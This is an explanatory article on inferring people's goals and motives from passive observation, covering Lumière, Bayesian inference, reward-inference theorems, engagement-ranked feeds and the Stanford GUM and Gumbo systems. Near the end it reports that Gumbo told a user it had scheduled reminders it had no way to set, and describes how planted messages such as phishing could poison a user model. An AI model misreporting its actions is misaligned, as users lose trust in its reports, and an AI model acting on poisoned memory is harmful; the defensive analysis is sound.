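# Inferring a person's goals from passive observation: accuracy, self-knowledge and the right to correct

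## What it means to infer a person's goals from behaviour

Goal inference means using what people do to work out what they want. Computer programs now attempt it using the traces people leave on their own screens. Suppose someone fills in a budget spreadsheet, looks up school districts in a city they have never visited and messages their partner about one of the schools. These acts take place in different programs, perhaps on different evenings, but together they look like planning a move. The move presumably serves some longer-term purpose, but the screen shows much less about that. The person may want a stable home for a growing family, or may want to leave a place where they no longer belong. Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) use this case in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* to argue that more data or a better model will not always show which goal is the real one.

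The difference between inferring a task and inferring its purpose matters once a program acts on its conclusion. A program that has inferred only the task can offer a better apartment filter. One that has concluded that the move is for a growing family would bring up schools and household finances, which helps if that is the reason but not if the person mainly wants to leave where they live now. A program should be less confident about the task than about the act, and least confident about the purpose. It has a record of the person editing the spreadsheet. From that it can infer fairly safely that they are planning a move, though they might be doing the sums for a sister, but it can only guess at the purpose of the move.

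### Records, conclusions and goals

Passive observation means recording what a person does without asking them about it. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) draws on a month of ordinary phone use by 20 people, about 1,800 hours of screen time. Software turned the screenshots into more than 360,000 short descriptions of actions, and nobody had to perform a set task or label anything.

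From such material, a system keeps a user model, a stored set of statements or numbers that represent the person. For the person planning the move, the model might contain "has a partner", "is comparing school districts" and "wants a stable home for the family". These entries look alike in storage, although the first two restate things the person typed or did and the third appears nowhere in the record.

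*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory from inference. Memory is user information that an assistant stores from past conversations and reuses in later ones. An inference is a conclusion about a person that goes beyond what they said or did. In the paper's example, Alice asks a chatbot to help her write to her manager for sick leave. The assistant can store the fact that she asked for sick leave, but it would have to infer her role at work, her relationship with her manager and the state of her health. Her request contains very little about these, so the language model behind the chatbot fills in the rest from general knowledge of how workplaces run and how employees write to their managers. Anyone can check the stored fact by rereading Alice's message, but that won't show whether an inference, such as how well she gets on with her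 manager, is correct.

A motive is the reason behind a particular piece of behaviour. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two statements about a user called Amy. The first is that she writes her paper in Overleaf, an online editor popular with academics, and the second is that she prefers Overleaf because it reinforces her sense of herself as a serious academic. The second statement is a claim about motive, and it could be false even if Amy uses Overleaf every day.

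A striving is a goal that a person keeps pursuing across many activities over a long time. The psychologist Robert Emmons introduced the term in the 1980s and measured strivings by having people write them down. *A Three‐Domain Personality Analysis of a Mentally Tough Athlete* applies an adapted version of this method to a footballer, Wade. The researchers asked him to list at least ten things he was typically trying to do in football, gave "trying to support my teammates" as an example, and told him to leave out one-time concerns. He then rated each striving on measures such as how committed he was to it and how much effort it took. In the relocation case, finding out whether the move is affordable is the motive for opening the spreadsheet. Giving the family a settled life would be a striving, because it would outlast the move and also influence the choice of a job or the use of savings.

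Emmons's strivings were goals that people reported. Sapkota and colleagues borrow the concept but have their software propose the list, which requires two further terms. A stated goal is one the person names when asked, while an endorsed goal is one the person stands by after seeing the evidence and thinking it over. These are often, but not always, the same.

A birth certificate or a lease can show that an inferred age or address is wrong. There is no comparable record of a person's goals, so an inference about them can be checked only against the person's own word or more behaviour, which may be just as ambiguous as the behaviour that prompted the inference. Goals also change without leaving a dated record. For example, someone may start out looking for lower rent and only later begin to think about children.

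A mistaken inference can fit its evidence perfectly. One of Zhao and colleagues' participants was on spring break during the observation period, and some of the resulting statements described who she was that week but clashed with how she saw herself in general. A participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study found that the software had inferred a standing habit from a single request. Both are misattributions, inferences that assign a person a goal, motive or pattern that is not theirs. A more careful reading of the record would not necessarily have exposed either mistake.

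### Three meanings of "accurate"

Without an outside record, researchers have to decide what counts as getting a goal right. The simplest way is to compare the inference with what the person says. Zhao and colleagues showed people statements about themselves and asked how far they agreed that each was accurate, on a scale from −3 to +3. This test is probably easier to pass than it looks, since agreeing with a program's sentence is easier than coming up with the same goal unprompted. The answer can also depend on the wording of the question. Sapkota and colleagues asked separately whether a statement described something the participant did or tried to do, and whether it captured something that currently mattered to them. For "trying to keep to a budget", the person with the spreadsheet could say yes to the first question but not to the second.

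Researchers can also ignore what people say and compare predictions with what they do next. Shaikh and colleagues trained a model, LongNAP, to read a person's recent screen activity, search its own earlier notes about that person, and predict their next actions. Another language model then scored each predicted sequence from 0 to 1 for its similarity to what the person did. Of the predictions, 17.1% scored 0.5 or more, which the researchers count as well aligned. There are thousands of possible next actions at any moment, so this result is better than it may sound. Among the predictions in which the system was highly confident, the share rose to 26%. This is some evidence of calibration, the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right, although about three in four of the confident predictions still scored below 0.5.

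The score is based only on behaviour. In one illustration, a person switches between a cricket match and a dashboard for tracking experiments. A candidate sequence that includes visits to both but gets many of the clicks wrong scores 0.52, regardless of why the person would watch cricket while their experiments run.

Endorsement is the slowest and most demanding of the three tests. The person considers the evidence behind an inference, then either stands by the goal or does not. Researchers have to show people the inference to run this test, and doing so may change what the test is meant to measure. Sapkota and colleagues point to growing evidence that an AI system's picture of a person can change how that person sees themselves.

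The relocation case shows that an inference can match what a person says and predict what they do, but fail the test of whether they endorse it on reflection. Suppose the program infers that the person wants a cheaper city. When a researcher asks, the person agrees, since this is what they have been telling their friends. Over the following week they compare rents and open a mortgage calculator, roughly as the inference would predict. Then they go through the record carefully and notice that they looked up schools before prices, and that two cities on the shortlist cost more than the one they live in. They reject the inference and decide that they wanted a settled home for the family all along.

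Conversely, the person might flatly deny at first that they want to leave a place where they no longer belong, then accept that inference a month later. Predicting their behaviour would have done little to help choose between that goal and the family one, because both lead to the same school searches and calls to removal firms. Theorists have proved a general version of this point. A program might also predict the evening's session with the spreadsheet from habit alone, without modelling any goal. And a correct inference can predict badly. If a job offer in the new city falls through, the person stops searching even though they still want a stable home.

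### How well people know their own reasons

Two of the three tests rest on the person's word, and psychologists have long had reason to doubt that kind of testimony. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked where people get the explanations they readily give for taking a job, getting married or moving to a new home. In one of their studies, interviewers posing as consumer researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People picked the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers raised it, nearly everyone denied that it had played a part.

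Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their judgements by choosing a plausible cause, based on everyday theories about what makes people do things, rather than by observing the actual cause. Their explanations are correct when the true cause is also an obvious one. In a study that supports this view, readers said that a particular passage had added to the emotional impact of an extract from a novel, but removing it made no detectable difference. Other readers, who had first read the extract without the passage, predicted almost exactly the effect that the first group reported.

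A language model that fills the gaps in Alice's email also relies on general knowledge of how people behave. If the model and a person agree that the move is for the sake of the family, their agreement doesn't establish that they are right, because both may have settled on the most plausible explanation, whether or not it is true.

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people's reports are sometimes correct, and they chose which situations to study largely because they expected people to get them wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, objects that the stocking study tests whether people know the causes of a decision, which is different from knowing the process of deciding. The objection has some force for life goals. A person may not know that a colleague's passing remark prompted their search for a new city and still know quite well what they hope to find there. The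 1977 findings therefore count more heavily against people's accounts of why they started looking than against their accounts of what they want.

Vazire (2010), in *Who Knows What About a Person?*, compared how accurately people judge their own personalities with how accurately others judge them. The 165 participants rated themselves, and four friends and up to four strangers also rated each participant. Vazire then compared the self-ratings and friends' ratings with participants' behaviour and performance in the laboratory. To measure anxiety, for example, participants gave a speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies in front of a stern-looking experimenter, and coders searched the videos for nervous movements of the hands and mouth. According to Vazire's essay *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (National Humanities Center, 2010), people judged their own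 anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did. Friends were better judges of intelligence and creativity, and the two were about equally accurate on talkativeness and assertiveness.

Goals seem to belong mostly with the inner traits, which people judge well in themselves. Vazire writes in the same essay that people typically know their own hopes and preferences better than anyone else does, and in a piece for the Association for Psychological Science advises trusting them about their mental and emotional life. But friends were better judges of the traits that people most want to have, and some goals are more flattering than others. It is more pleasant to admit to "building a stable home" than to running away, so the person planning the move might be a poor judge of which is the real goal. This stretches the finding, since Vazire tested traits and not goals.

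Vazire could show that friends sometimes know a person better than the person does because the laboratory tasks supplied an imperfect but independent measure. It is hard to think of a comparable task for a life goal. When a program and a person disagree about why the person is moving, the person is the main check on the program, but a fallible one who may be unable to explain the real reason. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which people struggled to put their motives into words even when asked. One of Sapkota and colleagues' participants could tell that an inferred goal was wrong but couldn't supply the right one: "I don't really know what the goal is myself". People are more reliable about their circumstances. They know which week was a holiday, which request was a one-off and whose budget was in the spreadsheet, and a program that sees only the screen often cannot learn these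 things without asking.

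## Lumière, 1998, and why actions do not settle goals

Researchers at Microsoft encountered this limit early. In 1993 they started the Lumière project, an attempt to work out from mouse and keyboard activity what a person using office software was doing and what help they needed. Horvitz, Breese and colleagues described the work in *The Lumière Project* (1998). By then Microsoft had shipped a derivative in Office '97 as the Office Assistant, the animated helper many people remember as a paper clip.

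The goals were small. Horvitz and colleagues use "goal" to mean a task or subtask the user is focusing on, such as making a chart, and "need" to mean the information or automated step that would make the task easier. In the relocation example, Lumière would have tried to help only with the spreadsheet.

### Watching through the keyhole

Before building anything, the team worked with psychologists to find out whether human experts could do the job. They used a "Wizard of Oz" design, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. Volunteers of varying skill worked on tasks in Excel, believing an experimental help system was following them. In another room, an expert who did not know the tasks watched a copy of the screen and typed advice that appeared on a second monitor beside the volunteer.

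The experts could recognise goals this way, but they found it hard and were usually unsure. Sometimes the answer came to them suddenly after some confusion. Their wrong guesses did more harm than the team had expected of a system labelled experimental, because volunteers read the advice carefully and often began trying the features it described. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed right and sent more advice along the same lines.

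This is a problem for any system that both infers goals and acts on them. If a program guesses that the person planning a move wants a family house and shows them some, their clicks partly result from that guess. The experts learned to hold back, to give advice in small steps and to phrase it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then..."). Horvitz and colleagues give no counts for any of this, so the studies don't show how often a skilled observer gets a goal right.

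### From clicks to an offer of help

Because ordinary Excel did not report what its users were doing, its developers made a special version that passed on low-level events, such as a menu opening or the user selecting a row of cells. The Lumière team then wrote a small language for combining these events into patterns. It had operators for detecting events in a given order, counting how often an event occurred within a set time, and detecting a period with no action. A designer could use them to define patterns such as "the user scrolled and then paused" or "menu surfing", which meant searching through one menu after another. The program could lengthen or shorten its time limits to suit each user's speed.

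Lumière used the patterns as evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached to the links. One small part of the network estimated whether the user needed help. A user who needs help is more likely to pause and to surf the menus, but a distraction, such as a ringing phone, also makes a pause more likely. A pause alone could therefore mean either, while a pause with menu surfing suggests that the user needs help. The user's expertise and the difficulty of the task also affected the estimate. Experts helped to set the probabilities, and the network for Excel covered about 40 problems. If the user typed a question, the program searched it for any of about 600 terms and combined this evidence with the evidence from the user's actions.

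People's goals can change while a program is observing them. Modeling this fully would mean linking the goal at each moment to the one before it, which takes much more computation. The prototype instead estimated only the present goal and gave older evidence less weight. For certain kinds of evidence, experts chose how long it kept its full weight and how fast that weight then decayed, in some cases as a half-life counted in user actions. This suits making a chart, which takes minutes, but evidence for a striving may be weeks apart. A program that discounted evidence this quickly would give almost no weight to the school searches by the time the person called a removal firm.

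Lumière separately estimated what the user needed and how likely they were to welcome help at that moment. When that likelihood passed a threshold, a small window opened with a suggestion. In one example, the window appears after a user searches through several menus, selects the whole spreadsheet and pauses. The window had a slider, which the team called a volume control, for raising or lowering the threshold. If the user ignored the window, it closed with a short apology, and the program made no further offer until its list of likely topics changed.

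The researchers also experimented with setting the threshold by weighing the benefit of a good suggestion against the harm of a bad one. Suppose a good suggestion saves the user 60 seconds and a bad one wastes 20. Offering a suggestion then saves time on average if the probability that it is right exceeds 25%, since 0.25 × 60 equals 0.75 × 20. The threshold is higher for someone who hates interruptions, because a bad suggestion bothers them more.

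Users could move the slider, declare their level of expertise or type a question. Horvitz and colleagues describe no way of telling the program directly that it had inferred the wrong goal, and they don't report how often it inferred the right one. The program could calculate which missing fact would be most useful, and they note that it could ask people about their goals. But their work on Excel concentrated on software that watched users and waited for questions.

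The Office Assistant that Microsoft shipped did much less than this. It covered up to thousands of goals in each program, but with shallower models. It kept no lasting profile of the user and did not estimate their competence. It considered only a few recent, simple actions, and ignored these when the user typed a question. It also did not calculate when to interrupt, so users saw the results of the Bayesian inference only if they asked for help.

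On the project's web page, *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz recounts that the uninvited tips came from a separate, fairly simple set of rules that the Office team added to bring the character forward. He adds that the researchers worried it would distract people. Horvitz had a reason to distinguish these rules from Lumière, but his account fits the 1998 paper. The Assistant's interruptions are therefore poor evidence about how well Lumière inferred goals or timed its help.

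### Bayes' rule and the relocation example

Lumière's network relies on Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a goal G after a piece of evidence E:

P(G | E) = P(E | G) × P(G) / P(E)

P(G), the prior, is the probability of the goal before the evidence arrived. P(E | G), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if the person had that goal. P(E) is the probability of the evidence across all candidate goals, and dividing by it makes the goals' probabilities add to one. The result, P(G | E), is the posterior.

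Suppose a program assigns a probability of 0.6 to the goal of a stable home for the family and 0.4 to the goal of leaving a community where the person no longer belongs. It then records an evening of school searches, which has a likelihood of 0.5 under either goal. Multiplying each probability by 0.5 gives 0.30 and 0.20, and dividing each product by their sum gives 0.6 and 0.4 again. A hundred more such evenings would not change the probabilities.

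Then the person rejects every home within easy reach of their current friends. Assume that someone who wants a stable home would do this with probability 0.1, and someone who wants to leave the community with probability 0.4.

| Goal | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable home | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.22 ≈ 0.27 |
| Leaving the community | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.22 ≈ 0.73 |

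One choice has reversed which goal is more probable, because people with the two goals would make that choice at different rates. But the figures 0.1 and 0.4 come from a theory of how people with each goal behave, not from the record of this person's behaviour. If the homes near the friends also stand beside a motorway, a parent looking for a quiet place might reject them as readily as a parent with the other goal. Both likelihoods would then be 0.4, and the posteriors would go back to 0.6 and 0.4.

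The example also allows only two goals. If the real reason for the move is a sick parent in the new city, the program can't infer it from any evidence, because a goal that isn't on the list always has a probability of zero. *MindZero* (2026), a method for inferring users' beliefs and goals as they act, still frames the task as Bayesian inference but points out that the exact calculation can be impossible in practice. There are unlimited possible mental states, and finding the likelihood for each one requires working out how a person in that state would plan.

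### Opposite goals behind the same behaviour

It would be convenient if a long enough record could supply the theory of behaviour as well as the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that it cannot. They treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function, R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, p, the person's way of turning those scores into action. The planner contains the person's good sense and all their biases. Together the two produce a policy, π, which specifies what the person would do in every situation:

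p(R) = π

The observer sees a person's policy π and wants to infer their reward function R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows all of π, so further watching would add nothing. Even then, the observer can't determine R from π alone, because for any reward function there is some planner that turns it into the observed behaviour. It is like having to name the first of two numbers knowing only that their product is 12.

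Three explanations always fit every observed action. In the first, the person planning the move is perfectly rational and values exactly what they do, so every school search and phone call scores 1 and anything else scores 0. In the second, they have the opposite goal, so those same actions score −1, but they are perfectly bad at pursuing it and reliably pick the worst option available. In the third, the person wants nothing, and their planner would produce the same actions whatever the goal.

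Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more realistic example. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only an unlikely hand of four tens would beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his manner that he holds the tens. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but calling makes sense under either explanation. They accept that watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would help in practice, but say this is only because human observers already assume a great deal about how other people think.

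Other kinds of ambiguity about goals cause fewer problems. Doubling every score doesn't change what a person prefers, and observers who know that someone is rational can resolve other doubts by watching that person in more situations. When the person's rationality is unknown, watching more situations may not help, and a program that acts on a reward function that fits the behaviour could cause a loss at least half as large as the worst one possible.

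### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Most people would dismiss the second and third explanations as absurd. Scientists often rule out absurd explanations by preferring simple ones, and Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether that works here. They measured an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out.

Any explanation that fits has to reproduce the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The three odd explanations add hardly anything to that description, so they are close to the shortest available. For example, "Whatever this person does scores 1" adds only a line of code.

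A sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones because it has to state what the person wants, where they fall short of it and by how much. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. But reversing both the goal and the planner takes very little code, so a sensible account of a person and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

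Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd explanations are among the simplest if the programming language is reasonable. They conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are much longer, and support this with evidence about human biases and the long failure to find a simple theory of rationality. They also show that a preference for simplicity would still fail if it counted a program's running time as well as its length.

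### Assumptions about human error

People constantly attribute goals to one another and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they include a view of what counts as a roughly reasonable way to act. They suggest that a small number of them, with enough data, might be enough to infer goals. One such assumption might be that people usually choose what serves their goals, with some mistakes. That rules out the person who is perfectly bad at everything and gives a program some basis for likelihoods such as 0.1 and 0.4.

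Asking the person can also help distinguish between the two goals. If they reply that they no longer feel at home where they live, that reply, unlike the school searches, is much more probable under one goal than the other. Some later systems ask users for context for this reason. But a reply is also behaviour, and inferring a goal from it requires assuming that people know what they want and say so honestly. That assumption seems safer than most theories of what a school search means, although Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers would have misled anyone who relied on their explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

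Since no theory of human error will be exactly right, it matters how much harm a slightly wrong one does. Researchers have studied this in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers rewards from behaviour. The standard methods assume that people choose the best action, or choose better actions more often than worse ones.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, simulated what happens when that assumption fails. In some of their tests, a character on a grid can stop at a nearby square worth 1 or take a longer and more dangerous route to a square worth more. A short-sighted character stops at the nearby square, so an observer who assumes normal foresight will tend to underestimate how much the character values the distant one. A program would make the same mistake if it observed someone watching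 television every evening and inferred that they cared little about moving.

Hong and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a tiny error in the assumed model of behaviour can produce a huge error in the inferred reward. To construct that case, they had to place the person's oddities at exactly the actions the observer happened to see, which they consider unlikely in real life. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the expected error in the reward is at most a constant times the average gap between assumed and actual behaviour, so a more accurate model of behaviour guarantees a tighter limit on the error. The main condition is roughly that an action which becomes less attractive as some value rises does not later become attractive again. They found simple navigation problems that violate this condition.

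They then tested the observer on ten volunteers playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was. The volunteers tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer that assumed they were expert pilots would infer the wrong location. The observer's error shrank as the researchers moved its assumptions closer to how the volunteers flew.

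Skalse and Abate are less hopeful. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they worked out how far behaviour can depart from the standard assumptions before the inferences go wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the resulting errors and concluded that very mild mistakes about behaviour can lead to very large mistakes about preferences. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice. They also criticise the measure of error Hong and colleagues use, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank every course of action in opposite orders.

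These objections carry more weight than the landing test when the goals are life goals. A single number could describe the pad's true position, and everyone knew the player was trying to land on it. For the person planning a move, at least two possible goals fit the school searches equally well, and nobody has listed all the possible goals.

### When prediction is mistaken for understanding

These theorems concern idealised agents, but Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that the same difficulty affects software already in wide use. An inversion problem arises when designers have data only on behaviour and must work backwards to a mental state, such as a preference. A sonar operator works backwards from echoes, using the physics of sound in water to turn return times into distances. Behavioural data look easier to interpret than echoes, and Kleinberg and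 colleagues think this is why designers so often skip the theory linking behaviour to mental states.

They imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. The pantry never runs out of milk. But the owner has a weakness for Doritos, which they have controlled by buying only small bags. Because the Doritos always run out, the pantry orders bigger bags, then more of them. Its predictions are excellent, but the owner eats more Doritos than they want to. They like much else about the pantry but are ambivalent about it overall. More data would only improve its predictions of how much the owner eats.

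An audit of Facebook by a team that included two of the paper's authors found something similar. The news feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than posts by friends of the user's own race, even after the researchers allowed for the user's interest in the content. The same users valued the two groups' posts about equally in a survey. The bias did not appear in Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more slowly. Kleinberg and colleagues take this as evidence that the feed had learned from quick, automatic clicks.

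Their remedies are partial. A designer can compare automatic behaviour, such as clicking, with more deliberate behaviour, such as reading to the end or writing a comment, and be wary where the two differ. A platform can also survey a small group about what they want, learn how the answers relate to behaviour, and apply the result to everyone else. In their example, a survey might find that 50-year-olds deeply regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week, while teenage athletes mind much less. A program that cannot tell which motive is at work could at least record that several are possible and hold off on the large bags.

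All this depends on a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Kleinberg and colleagues define preferences as what people would choose if they chose more deliberately, so they treat buying small bags as better evidence of a person's preferences than emptying large ones. Most people would probably agree about Doritos, but the eating record alone cannot justify that judgment. Zhao and colleagues, whose software uses a language model to infer motives, cite Kleinberg and colleagues' paper. Ludwig and Mullainathan, who co-wrote it, have since taken a different approach with other colleagues. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (2025), they propose that algorithms could act as thought partners and help people work out their own considered preferences.

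In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared users' engagement to their stated wishes. Twitter ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for instance by replying or by lingering for at least two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 US users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that each person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and answered, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

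Overall, participants rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they rated its choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. The political tweets it chose were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it, so a longer visit did not mean that users were getting the political tweets they wanted.

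The differences in stated preference are small, and the overall result suggests that engagement contains some information about what people want. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and the study covered only one short period. A later two-month experiment covered roughly 20 million posts (Northwestern University, 2026). One of its feeds gave less prominence to very frequent posters and to posts likely to be toxic. Users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before, which is hard to explain if they had engaged with such posts because they really wanted to see them.

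Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline for each participant from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection. But many participants wanted to hear less from people they disagreed with, and the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed at about the same level.

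## Two Stanford systems that infer preferences and motives from screenshots

Lumière could consider only the goals its designers had listed, whereas a large language model can read whatever is on the screen and describe in a sentence what the person seems to be doing or to want. Horvitz returned to the problem with a group at Stanford. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes their General User Model (GUM), which collects one-sentence descriptions of this kind while someone uses their computer.

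The researchers call these sentences propositions, and the system gives each one a confidence score. While the first author was writing the paper, their own GUM recorded that they were working through comments from their advisor (confidence 0.7) and struggling with the technical evaluation (0.5). The second proposition may have scored lower because it is about the author's state of mind, whereas the comments were visible on the screen.

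### How a screenshot becomes a proposition

The software takes a screenshot when the person types or clicks. A model that can read images transcribes the screen and describes what the person did over the last few screenshots. The system can also take in notifications, emails and other text.

Before the system processes this material further, a privacy audit estimates whether the person would expect the system to record it. The audit relies on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's view that information should flow only in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. It infers the person's norms from the GUM. In the researchers' example, a professor enters a banking password. The GUM already contains propositions that the professor is careful with login details and discusses money only with a spouse, so the audit blocks the new material. It would allow a work email about a conference.

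Another language model then writes a short rationale, a proposition and a confidence score from 1 to 10, which the system rescales to between 0 and 1. The model is told that people may pay little attention to a program on their screen, and that the top scores require explicit, direct evidence. In one example, the author switches between an unfinished paper and an ice cream video. The rationale is that they appear distracted, and the proposition is that they periodically look at ice cream recipes while writing.

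Each proposition also has a decay score, because "is eating ice cream" goes out of date sooner than "is a PhD student". When the system searches its propositions, it multiplies the relevance of each one by

exp(−2 × decay score × age in days)

If the system rescales decay scores as it does confidence, the lowest possible score is 0.1. A proposition with that score keeps 82% of its weight after a day, 25% after a week and about 0.25% after a month. "Wants a stable home for the family" would therefore almost disappear from the search within a month, unless new evidence produced a fresh version of it. Programs that query the GUM can turn this discount off.

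The system uses the search to compare each new proposition with similar old ones, and then revises them together. In the researchers' example, it already holds the proposition about looking at recipes while writing, with a confidence of 6 out of 10, and adds another, also at 6, that the author sent recipes to a colleague during a meeting. From these two incidents it infers a habit, "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with a confidence of 10. The author admits this is true, but the same step could lead the system to infer a firm wish to move from a few evenings of looking at school districts.

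Users can read, edit and delete their propositions or add new ones. They can also give a thumbs-down to a suggestion from an assistant that uses the GUM. The thumbs-down doesn't change any proposition directly, because the system treats it as one more observation to interpret.

### The email study and the Brier score

To test the propositions, Shaikh and colleagues recruited 18 people, mostly from an academic institution, who exported their last 200 emails. The system read the emails in order, and each participant then judged whether ten of its propositions were accurate. Participants judged 76% accurate overall, including every proposition with the highest confidence score. They also judged propositions from two simpler versions of the system, one that could revise propositions but not search older ones, and one that could do neither. They judged 73% and 74% of these accurate, so searching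 and revising made little difference to accuracy.

They made more difference to calibration, which the researchers measured with the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the system's confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the participant accepted the proposition and 0 if they rejected it:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(p − y)²

A proposition with a confidence of 0.8 contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it is right and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score the most. The full system scored 0.17, while the version that could revise but not search scored 0.36.

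A score of 0.17 means little without a comparison. A forecaster who gave every proposition a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25. One who gave every proposition a confidence of 0.76, without reading any of them, would score

0.76 × (1 − 0.76)² + 0.24 × (0 − 0.76)² ≈ 0.18

The GUM's scores were therefore about 0.01 better than giving every proposition a score of 0.76, a difference smaller than the study's margin of error of 0.03. But nobody could have chosen 0.76 without already knowing the results. Most of the GUM's error also came from underconfidence, since propositions were right more often than their scores implied. Raising all the scores would correct some of this, so they may separate right from wrong propositions better than the 0.17 result suggests.

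The researchers sampled propositions across the range of confidence scores and over time. This is a sensible way to test calibration, but it means neither 76% nor 0.17 describes a GUM's propositions as a whole. Overall accuracy could be lower if most of them are tentative guesses, or higher if most are safe facts.

The perfect result at top confidence is also weak evidence of how accurately the system infers goals, because the system gives its highest scores to propositions with explicit evidence, such as where someone works. Propositions that participants found uncomfortably accurate often had lower scores. For example, one GUM inferred from a few delivery orders that a participant valued convenience and was willing to pay for it.

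### Five days with Gumbo

Several participants said their email gave a narrow picture of their lives. For a second study, the researchers built Gumbo, an assistant that used a GUM made from screenshots. Five people, all acquaintances of the researchers or acquaintances of acquaintances, ran it on their own computers for five days. On the first day Gumbo only watched, and it offered suggestions on the other four.

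Gumbo decides when to interrupt by a calculation like the one the Lumière team tried. Let P be the probability that a suggestion is useful, B its benefit, F the cost of an unwanted suggestion and M the cost of withholding a wanted one. Interrupting is worthwhile when

P × B − (1 − P) × F > −P × M

which simplifies to P > F / (B + F + M). If B is 6 and both costs are 2, a 20% chance of being useful is enough. A language model estimates all four numbers from the propositions, so a wrong proposition can lead Gumbo to make a bad suggestion and also to overestimate how welcome it will be. Even with this calculation too many suggestions got through, and the researchers had to add a limit of one a minute.

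Participants accepted 79% of the propositions they judged, but the Brier score was 0.28. That is worse than the 0.25 from giving every proposition a confidence of 0.5, and much worse than the 0.17 from giving every one 0.79. Shaikh and colleagues still describe the propositions as calibrated, and again attribute the error to underconfidence. The Brier score is only a rough estimate because it comes from five people, but it gives no reason to trust the confidence scores.

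Some of the accepted propositions went well beyond behaviour. One participant agreed that they were unhappy with their job, and another agreed that they prioritised communication with their advisor over other people. A third felt validated by a proposition that their unread emails might be causing them stress. Of the other participants, one found such statements judgmental, and another would have hidden any proposition about their abilities, even a true one.

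A quarter of Gumbo's suggestions scored 6 or 7 out of 7. Gumbo also planned a move for one participant, who was impressed that it had details of their roommate, budget and destination. It worked out a schedule back from the move-in date and found moving services. This required recognising the task and having the relevant facts, but not the participant's reason for moving. Gumbo did use a preference when helping another participant with their honeymoon. The GUM had recorded that they enjoyed planning trips, so Gumbo offered ideas and left the itinerary to them.

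About a fifth of the suggestions were promising, but Gumbo failed to carry them out. For example, it told one participant that it had scheduled reminders, which it had no way to do.

### Mistaking other people's content for the user's

Much of what appears on a person's screen was written by someone else. In the email study, one GUM treated a phishing email the participant had received as evidence of the participant's interests. The participant said the resulting proposition was completely wrong but had a fairly high confidence score.

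Shaikh and colleagues warn that an attacker could do this deliberately by sending messages that change a person's GUM, which would influence every program that relies on it. They suggest that the system could ask people to confirm anything that seems out of character, or filter out suspicious content the way email programs filter spam. Asking the participant would probably have caught the phishing mistake, since they recognised it at once.

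That participant flagged three propositions as privacy violations. Participants in the email study flagged 7 of the full system's 180 propositions in total, and two of those flags came from another person, who was surprised to see their friends named. The researchers had asked participants not to judge any proposition they flagged, so the phishing mistake may not count against the 76%.

In the screen study, the audit let through sensitive material about one participant because that person had already discussed it with others. This reasoning conflicts with contextual integrity, under which telling a friend something private doesn't give permission to pass it to a different recipient. The participant wanted stricter standards than their own sharing implied, and a way to inspect the audit's decisions.

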